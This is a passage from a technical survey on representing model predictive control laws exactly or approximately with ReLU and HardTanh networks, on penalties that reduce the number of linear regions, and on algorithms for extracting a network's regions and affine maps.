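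One can see why $n+1$ neurons per layer are enough by computing the maximum one function at a time. In every layer, $n$ neurons copy the state, which a ReLU leaves unchanged because all entries are non-negative. The remaining neuron keeps track of the maximum. Let $M_k$ be the maximum of $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and let $t_k = M_k - f_k$ be its lead over the latest function. Then

$$t_1 = 0, \qquad t_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(t_{k-1} + f_{k-1}(x) - f_k(x)\big), \qquad M_K = t_K + f_K(x).$$

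The argument of the ReLU is $M_{k-1} - f_k$. If it is positive, the maximum remains $M_{k-1}$; otherwise, the maximum becomes $f_k$. This form of the network needs $K-1$ hidden layers, one fewer than the lemma's upper bound.

For the clipped law, a suitable decomposition is

$$\gamma(x) = \max(-0.7x,\,-1), \qquad \eta(x) = \max(-0.7x - 1,\,0).$$

For $x < -10/7$, the difference $\gamma - \eta$ is $-0.7x - (-0.7x - 1) = 1$. In the middle interval it is $-0.7x - 0 = -0.7x$, and for $x > 10/7$ it is $-1 - 0 = -1$. The recursion gives $\gamma = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x+1) - 1$ and $\eta = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x-1)$, and subtracting $\eta$ from $\gamma$ yields the formula of network A. The copying neurons are not needed because the second function in each maximum is a constant. The theorem as stated would use two networks, each with two layers of two neurons, for a total of eight hidden neurons instead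 of two.

With one state, the decomposition is easy to find for any law. Go through the breakpoints from left to right and assign every increase in slope to $\gamma$ and every decrease to $\eta$. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, give an example whose slopes are $0$, $-1.5$, $0.5$, $3$ and $1$, with breakpoints at $2/3$, $1$, $6/5$ and $2$. The slope rises at $1$ and $6/5$ and falls at $2/3$ and $2$, so five pieces become two convex functions with three pieces each:

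$$\gamma = \max(-x,\; x-2,\; 3.5x-5), \qquad \eta = \max(-x,\; 0.5x-1,\; 2.5x-5).$$

With several states, the creases of the law meet at corners and this recipe no longer works. Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros published a constructive proof for the general case, but Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to turn into an algorithm. Karg and Lucia did apply it to a small problem, an oscillator with two states and a horizon of one. The law for this problem has five regions and splits into two convex functions of three regions each.

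Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka also use the decomposition in the other direction, to write any continuous piecewise-affine law as a linear map of the solution of a linear program whose constraints depend on the state. For the clipped law, one such program minimises $z_1 - z_2$ subject to $z_1 \ge -0.7x$, $z_1 \ge -1$, $z_2 \le 0.7x + 1$ and $z_2 \le 0$, with $u = z_1 + z_2$. Every ReLU controller is therefore "optimal" for some linear program, but this is little evidence of its quality, because the cost $z_1 - z_2$ is unrelated to how the plant should behave.

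### Choosing a network before solving the MPC problem

The construction above requires the explicit law, which cannot be computed for larger problems. Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, give an algorithm that does not need it. The algorithm takes the plant, cost and constraints and returns the number and widths of the layers, with a guarantee that some choice of weights makes the network equal to the MPC law on a compact set of states.

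They start from the *lattice representation*, which builds a continuous piecewise-affine function from minima and maxima of its affine laws without listing any regions. For the clipped law it is

$$u = \min\big(1,\; \max(-0.7x,\, -1)\big).$$

The size of the network then depends on the number of distinct affine laws and the number of regions into which the order of their values divides the state space. In the example, both numbers are three. Ferlez and Shoukry bound these numbers from above by testing sets of linear inequalities from which the state has been eliminated. This takes much less computation than solving for the law, but it counts affine laws that may occur nowhere, so the network can be larger than necessary.

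Lupu and Necoara (2024), in *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws*, use the same min-max form with a different activation function. HardTanh clips its argument to an interval, so a single HardTanh neuron computes the whole clipped law. For a scalar law with $m$ affine functions and $l$ terms in the outer minimum, they prove that a network with at most

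$$\lceil\log_2 l\rceil + \lceil\log_2 m\rceil + 1 \ \text{ layers} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2l\,(1 + 2m + \lceil\log_2 m\rceil) - 2 \ \text{ hidden neurons}$$

is sufficient on a compact domain. With $l = 2$ and $m = 3$, the bounds allow four layers and 34 neurons for a law that needs one neuron. Their MPC problem has constraints on the inputs only, although the theorem itself holds for any min-max function.

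Lupu and Necoara argue that HardTanh networks need substantially fewer neurons than ReLU networks. They compare their bound, which is proportional to $lm$, with an earlier ReLU bound that is quadratic in the number of pieces. (Their introduction calls the ReLU bound exponential, citing the same work.) The advantage of the activation function itself cannot be large, however, because

$$\min(b, \max(a, v)) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - b).$$

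Replacing each HardTanh neuron with two ReLUs gives a ReLU network with the same number of layers and at most twice as many neurons. If the two bounds differ by more than this, the excess comes from the constructions used to obtain them. With the same replacement, the conversion methods for ReLU networks also apply to every HardTanh controller.

Their second design takes its structure from projected gradient descent. For box constraints on the inputs, each step of the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the gradient and then clips the result. This is an affine map followed by HardTanh, so $K$ steps make a $K$-layer network whose weights come directly from the MPC problem. In the running example, the gradient is $24u + 16.8x$. A step of length $1/24$ from any starting value $u$ gives $u - u - 0.7x = -0.7x$ before clipping, so one layer is exact. With several inputs, the algorithm usually only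 approaches the optimum, at a rate that depends on how unevenly the cost curves in different directions. Lupu and Necoara then train the weights to get a good approximation with few layers.

### How many hidden layers are enough

All these constructions add layers as the law becomes more complicated or the number of states grows. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) resolved an open question by proving that the minimum number of hidden layers that suffices for every continuous piecewise-affine function is two, for any number of inputs.

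The number of hidden layers needed reduces to the number needed to compute a maximum. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-affine function of $n$ inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus a maximum of $n+1$ affine functions. Since $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, one hidden layer can compare numbers in pairs, and repeating this with the larger number from each pair finds the maximum of $n+1$ numbers in $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ layers. Many researchers believed that this was optimal, but *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) disproved it by computing the maximum of five numbers in two layers instead of three. The formula is half a signed sum of nine terms, built from expressions such as $\max(x_1, x_3) + \max(x_1, x_4)$. If $x_1$ is the largest number, eight terms cancel in pairs and the ninth equals $2x_1$. *Shallower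 ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, 2026) used computer search to extend this to ten numbers, and to twelve in a September 2026 revision. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) independently found other formulas for five to eight numbers.

The number of hidden layers that each result guarantees to be sufficient is:

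| Inputs $n$ | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues | Brunck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The result of Brunck and colleagues appears in a recent preprint, but they give two different proofs, and Zimmermann (2026) explicitly constructs a two-layer network in *Two hidden layer suffice*. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026) lists another preprint by Tallavarjula and Rastegar that makes the same claim. One hidden layer is not enough with two or more inputs, because the creases of a one-layer network run along complete hyperplanes, while those of $\max(0, x_1, x_2)$ end at the origin.

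The theorem settles what two layers can represent, but it does not show how to build a small controller, because the known two-layer constructions can be very wide. Bakaev and colleagues report that the best known bound on the number of terms in the sum grows like $p^{n+1}$ for a function with $p$ distinct affine laws. With four states and a thousand laws, the bound is on the order of $10^{15}$. Even for the maximum of six numbers, *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with layers of 17 and 41 neurons, without claiming that these are minimal, whereas a three-layer tournament needs only 17 neurons in total. One of the two proofs by Brunck and colleagues also divides by $n!$ when it computes the maximum of $n$ numbers, so the weights need more digits as $n$ grows.

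### A trained network computes a different law

Engineers rarely construct the weights. Instead, they solve the MPC problem at many sampled states and train a network to reproduce the solutions. The theorems guarantee that a sufficiently large network has weights for which it equals the MPC law, but not that training finds them. Ferlez and Shoukry state their guarantee as the existence of such weights. Lupu and Necoara go further and conclude that a trained HardTanh network equals the MPC law if it has the sizes in their theorem. This does not follow, because training can stop at other weights, and even a network that fits finitely many samples perfectly can differ from the law between them.

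Suppose training gives both weights of network A the value $-0.69$ instead of $-0.7$, and everything else is correct. The largest error is then about 0.014, at $x = \pm 10/7$, which is small for most purposes. But the boundaries move from $\pm 1.429$ to $\pm 1.449$, and the middle law becomes $u = -0.69x$. Exact conversion reproduces this trained law and its regions, so a proof about the original MPC law does not automatically apply to the result.

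For their oscillator example, Karg and Lucia took the layer sizes from their theorem, which gave two networks, each with three hidden layers of three neurons. They obtained the weights by training on 1,000 random states and stopped when the largest error fell below 0.001. They counted this as exact, but it is a close approximation by the definition that conversion uses.

For larger problems they aim at approximation from the start. One of their two test plants consists of two masses between walls, connected by springs, with a force of at most 0.5 newtons on the right-hand mass. The other is an inverted pendulum on a cart. Both have four states and one input. The explicit laws have 2,317 regions at horizon seven for the masses and 1,638 at horizon ten for the pendulum. Karg and Lucia trained the networks on 25,952 and 88,341 samples respectively, and clipped the outputs to the permitted range.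 Over 10,000 simulations, they measured how long each controller took to bring all states to within 0.01 of the origin:

| Plant | Controller | Memory (kB) | Settling time relative to exact law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Exact law, horizon 7 | 691.9 | 1 |
| | Regions of horizon 6, refitted laws | 431.8 | 1.020 |
| | Network, 6 layers of 6 neurons | 1.93 | 1.015 |
| | Network, 1 layer of 43 neurons | 2.02 | 1.125 |
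| | Polynomial of degree 3 | 2.00 | 1.407 |
| Pendulum | Exact law, horizon 10 | 444.7 | 1 |
| | Regions of horizon 7, refitted laws | 191.5 | 1.897 |
| | Network, 6 layers of 10 neurons | 4.77 | 1.038 |
| | Network, 1 layer of 120 neurons | 5.63 | 1.060 |
| | Polynomial of degree 3 | 2.00 | 2.276 |

The deep networks use 0.28 and 1.07 percent of the memory of the exact laws and settle almost as fast. On a cheap microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory, one evaluation took 1.6 milliseconds for the masses and 3.8 for the pendulum. The program code took more than 23 kB in each case, so the weights were only a small part of what the device had to store.

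These savings come from approximation, not from the representation theorem. If each convex part of the 2,317-region law had as many affine functions as the law has regions, the theorem's two networks would each have 2,317 layers of five neurons. Storing their full weight matrices would take about 1.1 megabytes, more than the region list, though most of the entries would be zeros and ones that copy the state.

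The network also satisfied all constraints from fewer starting states than the exact law did, 97.7 percent as many with the masses and 95.1 percent as many with the pendulum. Clipping enforces the input limits but not the state limits. To enforce those too, Karg and Lucia propose replacing the network's output with the nearest input that keeps the next state in a set from which the constraints can always be satisfied. This correction is a small quadratic program, so the corrected controller is still piecewise affine, with additional regions. They do not address stability guarantees, and certificates for approximated MPC laws usually start from a bound on the approximation error.

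Converting such a network back into a region list can undo the saving in memory. The one-layer formula for four inputs gives about 67,000 regions for all 36 neurons of the network for the masses and about 524,000 for all 60 neurons of the pendulum network. Both figures refer to the whole input space and are probably too high for layers this narrow, but even a tenth of each would exceed the 2,317 and 1,638 regions of the laws that the networks approximate. If the explicit MPC law is available and fits in memory, verifying and running it may be easier than converting a network trained to imitate it.

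## Training a controller to have few regions

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce an error, regardless of how many regions result. An engineer who plans to convert the controller can keep the number down by choosing a smaller network, removing neurons after training, or adding a penalty on regions to the training objective.

### Smaller networks and fewer inputs

Removing inputs usually has the largest effect. With one hidden layer of 32 neurons, going from six inputs to four divides the region count by about 28. But the controller must still work without the missing inputs. For example, a pendulum controller cannot damp the swing if it no longer receives the speed and has no memory to estimate it from past angles.

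It is harder to say how far one can narrow the layers. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that a network trained to imitate an MPC law may fail to reproduce the law if it is too small and may be slow to evaluate if it is too large.

One can start with a small network and enlarge it until it passes a stability test. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, provide such a test for linear plants. They use mixed-integer programs to compute the largest difference between the network and the MPC law, and the greatest rate at which this difference changes with the state. If the largest difference is below a certain threshold, the state is confined to a set. If that set is small enough and the rate is also below a certain threshold, the closed loop is stable. A network that fails the test may still stabilise the plant.

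### Removing neurons after training

A neuron that is always off on the domain can be deleted, and one that is always on can be absorbed into the next layer. These steps preserve the function on the domain, but they don't reduce the number of regions, because a neuron that never switches creates no boundaries. Reducing the number generally requires changing neurons that do switch, which usually changes the control law.

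In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) simplified image classifiers by deleting neurons that were on for fewer than 10 percent of the training images and making neurons linear if they were off for fewer than 10 percent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut the average time to verify an image from 11.71 to 6.43 seconds, and accuracy fell from 98.99 to 98.94 percent.

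The same rule is riskier for a controller, because rare states may be emergencies. If the training states for network A lie mostly near the origin, the rule removes both switches and leaves $u = -0.7x$. At $x = 2$ the controller outputs $-1.4$, but the motor can deliver only $-1$. The motor clips the command, so the closed loop still has three pieces, and a proof that uses only the pruned network describes the wrong system.

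Pruning single weights affects the regions less directly. Xiao and colleagues set weights below 0.001 to zero, which makes the solver's equations shorter. This tilts the hyperplanes only slightly and doesn't change their number unless a neuron loses all its weights. The number of regions falls if pruning makes many hyperplanes parallel. With two inputs, 32 lines in general position form 529 regions, but 16 vertical and 16 horizontal lines form only $17 \cdot 17 = 289$.

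Two studies of optimisation problems that contain ReLU networks consider regions across the whole input domain. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used the region count as one measure of difficulty and found a trade-off between how redundant a network is and how hard it is to optimise over. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) summarise findings that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights can increase the number of neurons that never switch between active and inactive, and that dropout, which disables random neurons during training, made the later optimisation harder in some settings.

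The 2026 paper also gives a method for reducing the count after training. It first shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always off, so that they are always off, and deletes them. It then merges neurons whose on-off patterns are highly correlated, and finally shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always on. It also corrects the remaining network to compensate for part of the error. In a design problem with three chemical processes, Plate and colleagues cut the computing time by 40 to 50 percent and got solutions within 1 percent of the reference. They did not test the method on controllers.

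A bias shift works well on network A with the domain $[-1.43, 1.43]$, where the two outer regions are very narrow. Changing the hidden biases from $1$ and $-1$ to $1.001$ and $-1.001$ stops both neurons from switching. With an output bias of $-1.001$, the network computes $u = -0.7x$ on the whole domain, so three regions become one. Because the shift changes the control law, by at most 0.001, any proof should refer to the modified network.

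### A penalty on neurons that switch

Xiao and colleagues also discourage switching during training. Let $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ be a lower and an upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation over some set of inputs. The neuron contributes

$$-\tanh(1 + \underline{p}\,\overline{p})$$

to the training loss, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. If the bounds have the same sign, the neuron cannot switch and the term lies between $-1$ and $-0.76$. If they have opposite signs, the term rises towards $+1$ as their product becomes more negative. The hyperbolic tangent replaces a simple comparison of signs, which would give training no gradient to follow.

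The set of inputs is a small neighbourhood of each training image: all images whose pixels differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$. A neuron can therefore be stable around every training image and still switch state between one image and another. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a strong penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84 percent and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A milder penalty reduced the average solving time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds and accuracy from 98.94 to 98.68 percent. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The share of images that the solver could prove robust within two minutes rose from 7.09 to 20.27 percent, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69 to 40.45 percent.

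For a controller, the bounds can be computed over the whole operating range instead. In network A on the domain $[-2, 1]$, the first neuron's pre-activation lies between 0.3 and 2.4, so its penalty term is about $-0.94$. The second neuron's lies between $-1.7$ and $0.4$, so its term is about $-0.31$. Training can lower the second term by reducing that neuron's bias from $-1$ to $-1.4$, which keeps the neuron off across the domain and leaves only one region. The controller then no longer clips at $+1$ and outputs 1.4 at $x = -2$. A heavily weighted penalty can thus remove boundaries that the control law needs.

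### A penalty on boundaries near the data

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, penalise the distance between a training point and the nearest region boundary. The title refers to the size of the regions, not their number. In the notation of the conversion formulas, the distance is

$$d(x) = \min_{i,j} \frac{|(G_i x + g_i)_j|}{\lVert (G_i)_j \rVert},$$

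where $(G_i)_j$ is row $j$ of $G_i$ for the activation pattern at $x$. The penalty is $\max(0,\, 1 - d(x)/\gamma)$, so points further than $\gamma$ from every boundary contribute nothing. For network A at $x = 1$, the nearest boundary is at $10/7$ and $d = 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is about 0.57.

The full method has a second term of the same form for the distance to the boundary between two classes. This term has no counterpart in a controller with a continuous output, but the region term has its own effect. For a ten-layer network that classified traffic signs, the decision provably stayed the same within an average distance of 0.64 with both terms and 0.12 without the region term.

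Like Xiao and colleagues, Croce and colleagues worked with image classifiers. A solver took almost 2,000 minutes to check 1,000 MNIST images without the penalty and between 35 and 79 minutes with it. The solver stopped after two minutes on any image, which capped the total at 2,000 minutes, so the real speed-up is larger. In their main comparison, the penalty raised the test error of a convolutional network from 0.91 to 1.65 percent on MNIST and from 24.63 to 34.61 percent on CIFAR-10.

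### A penalty on regions along a safety boundary

The third penalty comes from *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which trains a ReLU network $b(x)$ as a *barrier function* for a control system. The states with $b(x) \ge 0$ form a set that the system should never leave, and at each moment a separate optimisation picks a control input that keeps it inside. Proving that such an input always exists requires examining every region of $b$ that touches the boundary $b(x) = 0$. The penalty aims to reduce the number of these regions.

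An activation pattern changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each entry by the smooth value $1/(1 + e^{-kz})$, where $z$ is the neuron's pre-activation and $k$ sets the steepness. This gives a vector $\phi(x)$. For large $k$, the squared distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ is close to the number of neurons that are on at one point and off at the other. The method collects the training points where $|b(x)|$ is small, groups them into $K$ clusters $T_1, \dots, T_K$ and adds

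$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|T_i|^2} \sum_{x,\,x' \in T_i} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2$$

to the loss. Because the sum compares points only within a cluster, distant parts of the boundary can keep different patterns. Two other loss terms penalise unsafe states inside the set and boundary states without a suitable control input. After each round of training, a verifier searches for states that violate the safety conditions and adds them to the training data.

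For a spacecraft docking problem with six states, the number of regions on the boundary depended on the weight of the penalty as follows:

| Barrier network | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| 2 layers of 16 | verifier timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

In the first two rows, the barrier covered the same share of the safe states with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the covered share shrank by about 6 percent in one of four networks for an aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk, where the count fell from 40 to 13. Zhang and colleagues report verification times of 9.8 and 60.1 seconds for two spacecraft networks, compared with 179 and 298.7 seconds for an earlier exact method. These times compare two verifiers, so they do not measure how much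 time the penalty saves.

The penalty applies to the barrier function network, not the controller. The formula uses only activation patterns, so it could also be applied to a controller network, but the results above don't show how much this would reduce control performance.

### Regions during reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, might develop many small regions where it operates most often. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested this on four simulated walking and swimming robots in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the PPO algorithm to train networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons. They joined successive states of a trajectory with straight lines and computed exactly how many region boundaries each line crossed.

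Along a fixed trajectory of the finished controller, the number of crossings rose by only about 50 percent during training. The current controller's trajectories grew longer as the robots learned to move, and the number of crossings per unit of length along them fell. At the end of training, this density was in the same range as on trajectories of random actions. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and slightly higher for deeper networks.

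Cohan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second algorithm, SAC, although training began differently. In networks trained to imitate a finished controller, however, density did not generally increase, and trajectories crossed significantly fewer boundaries. Retraining a controller by imitation may therefore simplify the part of the partition it uses, although these networks' trajectories were also shorter.

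The number of boundaries a line crosses is a poor guide to the number of regions in the whole partition. Random straight lines through the input space crossed about one boundary per neuron throughout training. HalfCheetah, one of the robots, has a state of 17 numbers. If its controller has a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, a line through the state space crosses about 64 boundaries, while the one-layer formula gives about $2 \times 10^{15}$ regions.

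### Why fewer regions near the data may not be enough

Full conversion has to list every region in the domain, including those that no trajectory enters. For one hidden layer with generic weights, moving the boundaries cannot change the number of regions in the whole space, but it can change the count in a bounded domain. With two inputs and lines in general position, a convex domain contains

$$1 + (\text{lines that cross it}) + (\text{intersection points inside it})$$

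regions. A penalty reduces this number only if it pushes lines or intersection points out of the domain. Pushing them away from the data may just move them to another part of it.

Suppose the same 16 vertical and 16 horizontal lines are placed so that eight lie near each side of a square. The centre is then one large region. If the state always stays there, the controller uses a single affine law. Penalties evaluated only at points well inside the centre are also close to their minimum. The square still has 289 regions, most of them in the corners.

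The objection therefore holds against all three penalties as published. Xiao and colleagues and Croce and colleagues measured the benefit of their penalties around individual images, and Zhang and colleagues counted only the regions on the safety boundary. By the rule of thumb for trained networks, the spacecraft network with two layers of 8 neurons has up to about 15,000 regions in the whole space. A drop from 2,868 to 418 regions on the boundary does not show whether the number elsewhere also fell.

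Penalty points can cover the whole operating range instead of coming from trajectories, but with many states they are far apart and region boundaries can pass between them. Bounds over the entire range leave no gaps, but they are loose in later layers. Even on the small neighbourhoods that Xiao and colleagues used, the simplest interval calculation overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 128.5 percent. On a larger set, more of the penalty would fall on neurons that do not actually switch. Whichever version one uses, the regions still have to be counted or sampled over the full domain after training, because a lower penalty does not guarantee fewer regions.

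### When a partial conversion is enough

One can avoid the problem by converting only an *invariant* set, which is a part of the state space that the closed loop never leaves. In the running example, the interval $[-10/7, 10/7]$ is invariant because the state halves at every step. The single law $u = -0.7x$ is therefore enough for any proof about trajectories that start there, but it does not cover other starting states. From $x = 6$, the state goes to $6.2$ and keeps growing, because the controller can subtract only 1 per step and the plant adds a fifth of the state.

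The invariance needs a proof too, and that proof must account for any disturbances that could push the plant out of the set. Some stability proofs are limited in this way from the start. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test problem with a controller for a simplified model of a quadrotor drone. The task is to prove stability only where a Lyapunov function, which must decrease along every trajectory, is below a given value.

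For a safety proof, it can be enough to check the regions along the boundary of the set, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. The method relies on continuous time, in which a trajectory must pass through the boundary to leave the set. In discrete time the state can jump across the boundary in one step, so the proof must also cover every interior region from which such a jump is possible.

The stability test of Fabiani and Goulart needs detailed information about the network only near the origin. If the network's largest error relative to the MPC law is small enough, every trajectory from a certain set ends up in a small neighbourhood of the origin. The second condition, which limits how fast the error changes, therefore has to hold only in that neighbourhood. The largest error still has to be computed over all permitted states, but a mixed-integer program can do this without a list of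 regions.

A partial list is less suitable for replacing the network at run time, because it has no control input for states outside the converted set. If the original network still runs as the controller and the list is used only for proofs, those states still receive a control input, but the proofs do not cover them.

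## Extracting the regions and their affine maps

For a single activation pattern, the recursion in the first section gives the law and the inequalities after a few matrix products. The hard part of extraction is finding the patterns that occur. In network B, only four of the 16 conceivable patterns have a region with an interior. Call the second-layer neurons $c_1$ (with pre-activation $a_1 - a_2 + 1$) and $c_2$ (with $a_1 - a_2 - 1$), and write each pattern in the order $a_1a_2c_1c_2$. Every extraction method should then produce this list:

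| Pattern | States | Range of $v = -0.7x$ | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | $x \le -10/7$ | $v \ge 1$ | $u = 1$ |
| 1010 | $-10/7 \le x \le 0$ | $0 \le v \le 1$ | $u = -0.7x$ |
| 0110 | $0 \le x \le 10/7$ | $-1 \le v \le 0$ | $u = -0.7x$ |
| 0100 | $x \ge 10/7$ | $v \le -1$ | $u = -1$ |

### Splitting the domain neuron by neuron

Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, convert fully connected ReLU networks of any size with linear programs and a MATLAB toolbox for polyhedra. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, calls the usual procedure region subdivision. It starts with a list of polyhedra that contains only the domain, and goes through the neurons in order from the first layer. On each polyhedron in the list, the pattern of all earlier layers is fixed, so the next neuron's pre-activation is an affine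 function of the state. The program cuts the polyhedron where this function is zero, keeps every part that has an interior, and records whether the neuron is on or off there. After the last neuron, the list contains the regions.

A linear program can test whether a part has an interior by looking for the largest ball that fits inside it:

$$\max_{x,\,r}\; r \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad a_i^\top x + r\,\lVert a_i \rVert \le b_i \quad \text{for every inequality } a_i^\top x \le b_i.$$

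If the program has no solution with $r \ge 0$, the part is empty. If the largest radius is zero, the part is flat, such as a single point or a piece of a boundary. For unbounded polyhedra, one adds an upper limit on $r$.

In network B, $a_1$ cuts the line at $x = 0$ into the half-lines $v \ge 0$ and $v \le 0$. Neuron $a_2$ switches at the same point, so its cuts produce only the same two half-lines and the single point $x = 0$, which the extraction discards because its radius is zero. On both half-lines $a_1 - a_2 = v$, so $c_1$ cuts only the half-line $v \le 0$, at $v = -1$, and $c_2$ cuts only the half-line $v \ge 0$, at $v = 1$. This gives the four regions in the table.

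This took 16 tests, two for each polyhedron in the list, which held one polyhedron at $a_1$, two at $a_2$, two at $c_1$ and three at $c_2$. Testing all 16 patterns directly would also have taken 16 tests, but splitting saves tests in larger networks. With one state and 20 neurons in a single layer, it needs at most $2(1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 420$ tests instead of 1,048,576. García Soto and Prabhakar point out that discarding an empty part at neuron $i$ of $N$ also eliminates the $2^{N-i}$ patterns that begin the same way.

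The typical failure is running out of memory. A later neuron may split any polyhedron in the list, so the program has to keep all of them, with their matrices, until the end. Vincent and Schwager note that a crash in the last layer leaves no usable result. The program can avoid most of this problem by following one polyhedron through all remaining neurons before starting on the next, because it can then write finished regions to disk.

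### Marching from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's own algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), works only with complete regions. It evaluates the network at one input, reads off the activation pattern, and computes that pattern's region. It then finds the region's *facets*, the faces that separate it from its neighbours, and crosses each facet to get the pattern on the other side. It repeats this for each new region, keeping a record of known patterns to avoid repeat visits, and stops when no unvisited neighbour is left. It reaches every region because the facets connect them all.

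A pattern gives one inequality per neuron, but most of these are redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. To find the facets, RPM scales each inequality so that $\lVert a_i \rVert = 1$, deletes duplicates, and solves

$$\max_x\; a_i^\top x \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad a_j^\top x \le b_j \quad \text{for all remaining } j \ne i.$$

If the maximum is at most $b_i$, inequality $i$ is redundant. Duplicate inequalities must be removed before this test, because two copies would each make the other look redundant, and deleting both would remove a real facet.

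In the worst case, finding the facets takes one linear program per neuron for each region. A faster method first computes the smallest axis-parallel box around the region, which takes two linear programs per input. An inequality that holds strictly on the whole box cannot define a facet, so it can be removed without its own linear program. In Vincent and Schwager's experiments, this test removed up to 90 percent of the redundant inequalities. For a controller with four inputs, 64 neurons and eight facets per region, the number of linear programs per region could fall from 64 to about 22: eight for the box, eight for the facets, and about six for the redundant inequalities that the test misses.

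Crossing a facet usually flips one neuron, but not always. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron keeps its setting unless its inequality coincides with the facet or reduces to $0 \le 0$. In either case, the algorithm recomputes the inequality with the new pattern of the earlier layers and chooses the setting that fits the other side. The inequality reduces to $0 \le 0$ when a neuron receives only zeros and has no bias. Take $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ followed by $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$. For $x < 0$ the pre-activation of $z_2$ is zero everywhere, but both neurons turn on when $x$ becomes positive. Flipping only $z_1$ would give a pattern that occurs only at $x = 0$.

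For network B, the traversal starts at $x = 1$, where the pattern is 0110. Its four inequalities are $x \ge 0$ (from $a_1$), $x \ge 0$ again (from $a_2$), $x \le 10/7$ (from $c_1$) and $x \ge -10/7$ (from $c_2$). The second duplicates the first, and the fourth is redundant because $x \ge 0$ implies it. Crossing the facet at $10/7$ flips $c_1$ and gives 0100, which has no further neighbours. The facet at $x = 0$ is the boundary for both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so crossing it flips both and gives 1010. Crossing that region's facet at $-10/7$ flips $c_2$ and gives 1011, the last region.

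The starting state has to lie in the interior of a region. The equilibrium $x = 0$ does not work here because its pattern, 0010, occurs only at that point. A slightly shifted or random state avoids the problem.

RPM needs much less memory than splitting. It can write each finished region to disk and keep only the pattern, which takes 38 bytes for 300 neurons. It also produces complete regions from the start, so a search for an unsafe state can stop as soon as it finds one. The running times that Vincent and Schwager report vary widely:

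- A model of an oscillator with two hidden layers of 20 neurons has 248 regions. Ten copies in a row, which predict ten steps ahead, have 33,946. Computing a region of attraction with all of them took 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop, or about 0.03 seconds per region.
- A network that describes an aircraft taxiing by camera has 93,298 regions on the chosen domain. Extracting them took 44 hours on a desktop computer, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

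The aircraft network chains a camera-image model, the controller and a motion model. In a larger network, each region has more inequalities to test and each test requires solving a larger linear program, so the running time depends on the network's size as well as the number of regions.

Marching is least reliable where boundaries coincide. If rounding makes two copies of a boundary look different, the program flips one neuron and misses the other. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperlyve* that RPM returned incorrect results for two networks in which many hyperplanes meet at the origin. Hyperplanes also meet at the origin in controllers without biases.

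### Converting each layer separately

García Soto and Prabhakar first convert every layer on its own, by splitting the space of that layer's inputs, and then combine the results in pairs. Suppose one part of the network computes $y = Sx + s$ on a polyhedron $P$, and the next part computes $Ky + k$ on a polyhedron $Q$. Together they give

$$KSx + Ks + k \qquad \text{on} \qquad \{x \in P : Sx + s \in Q\}.$$

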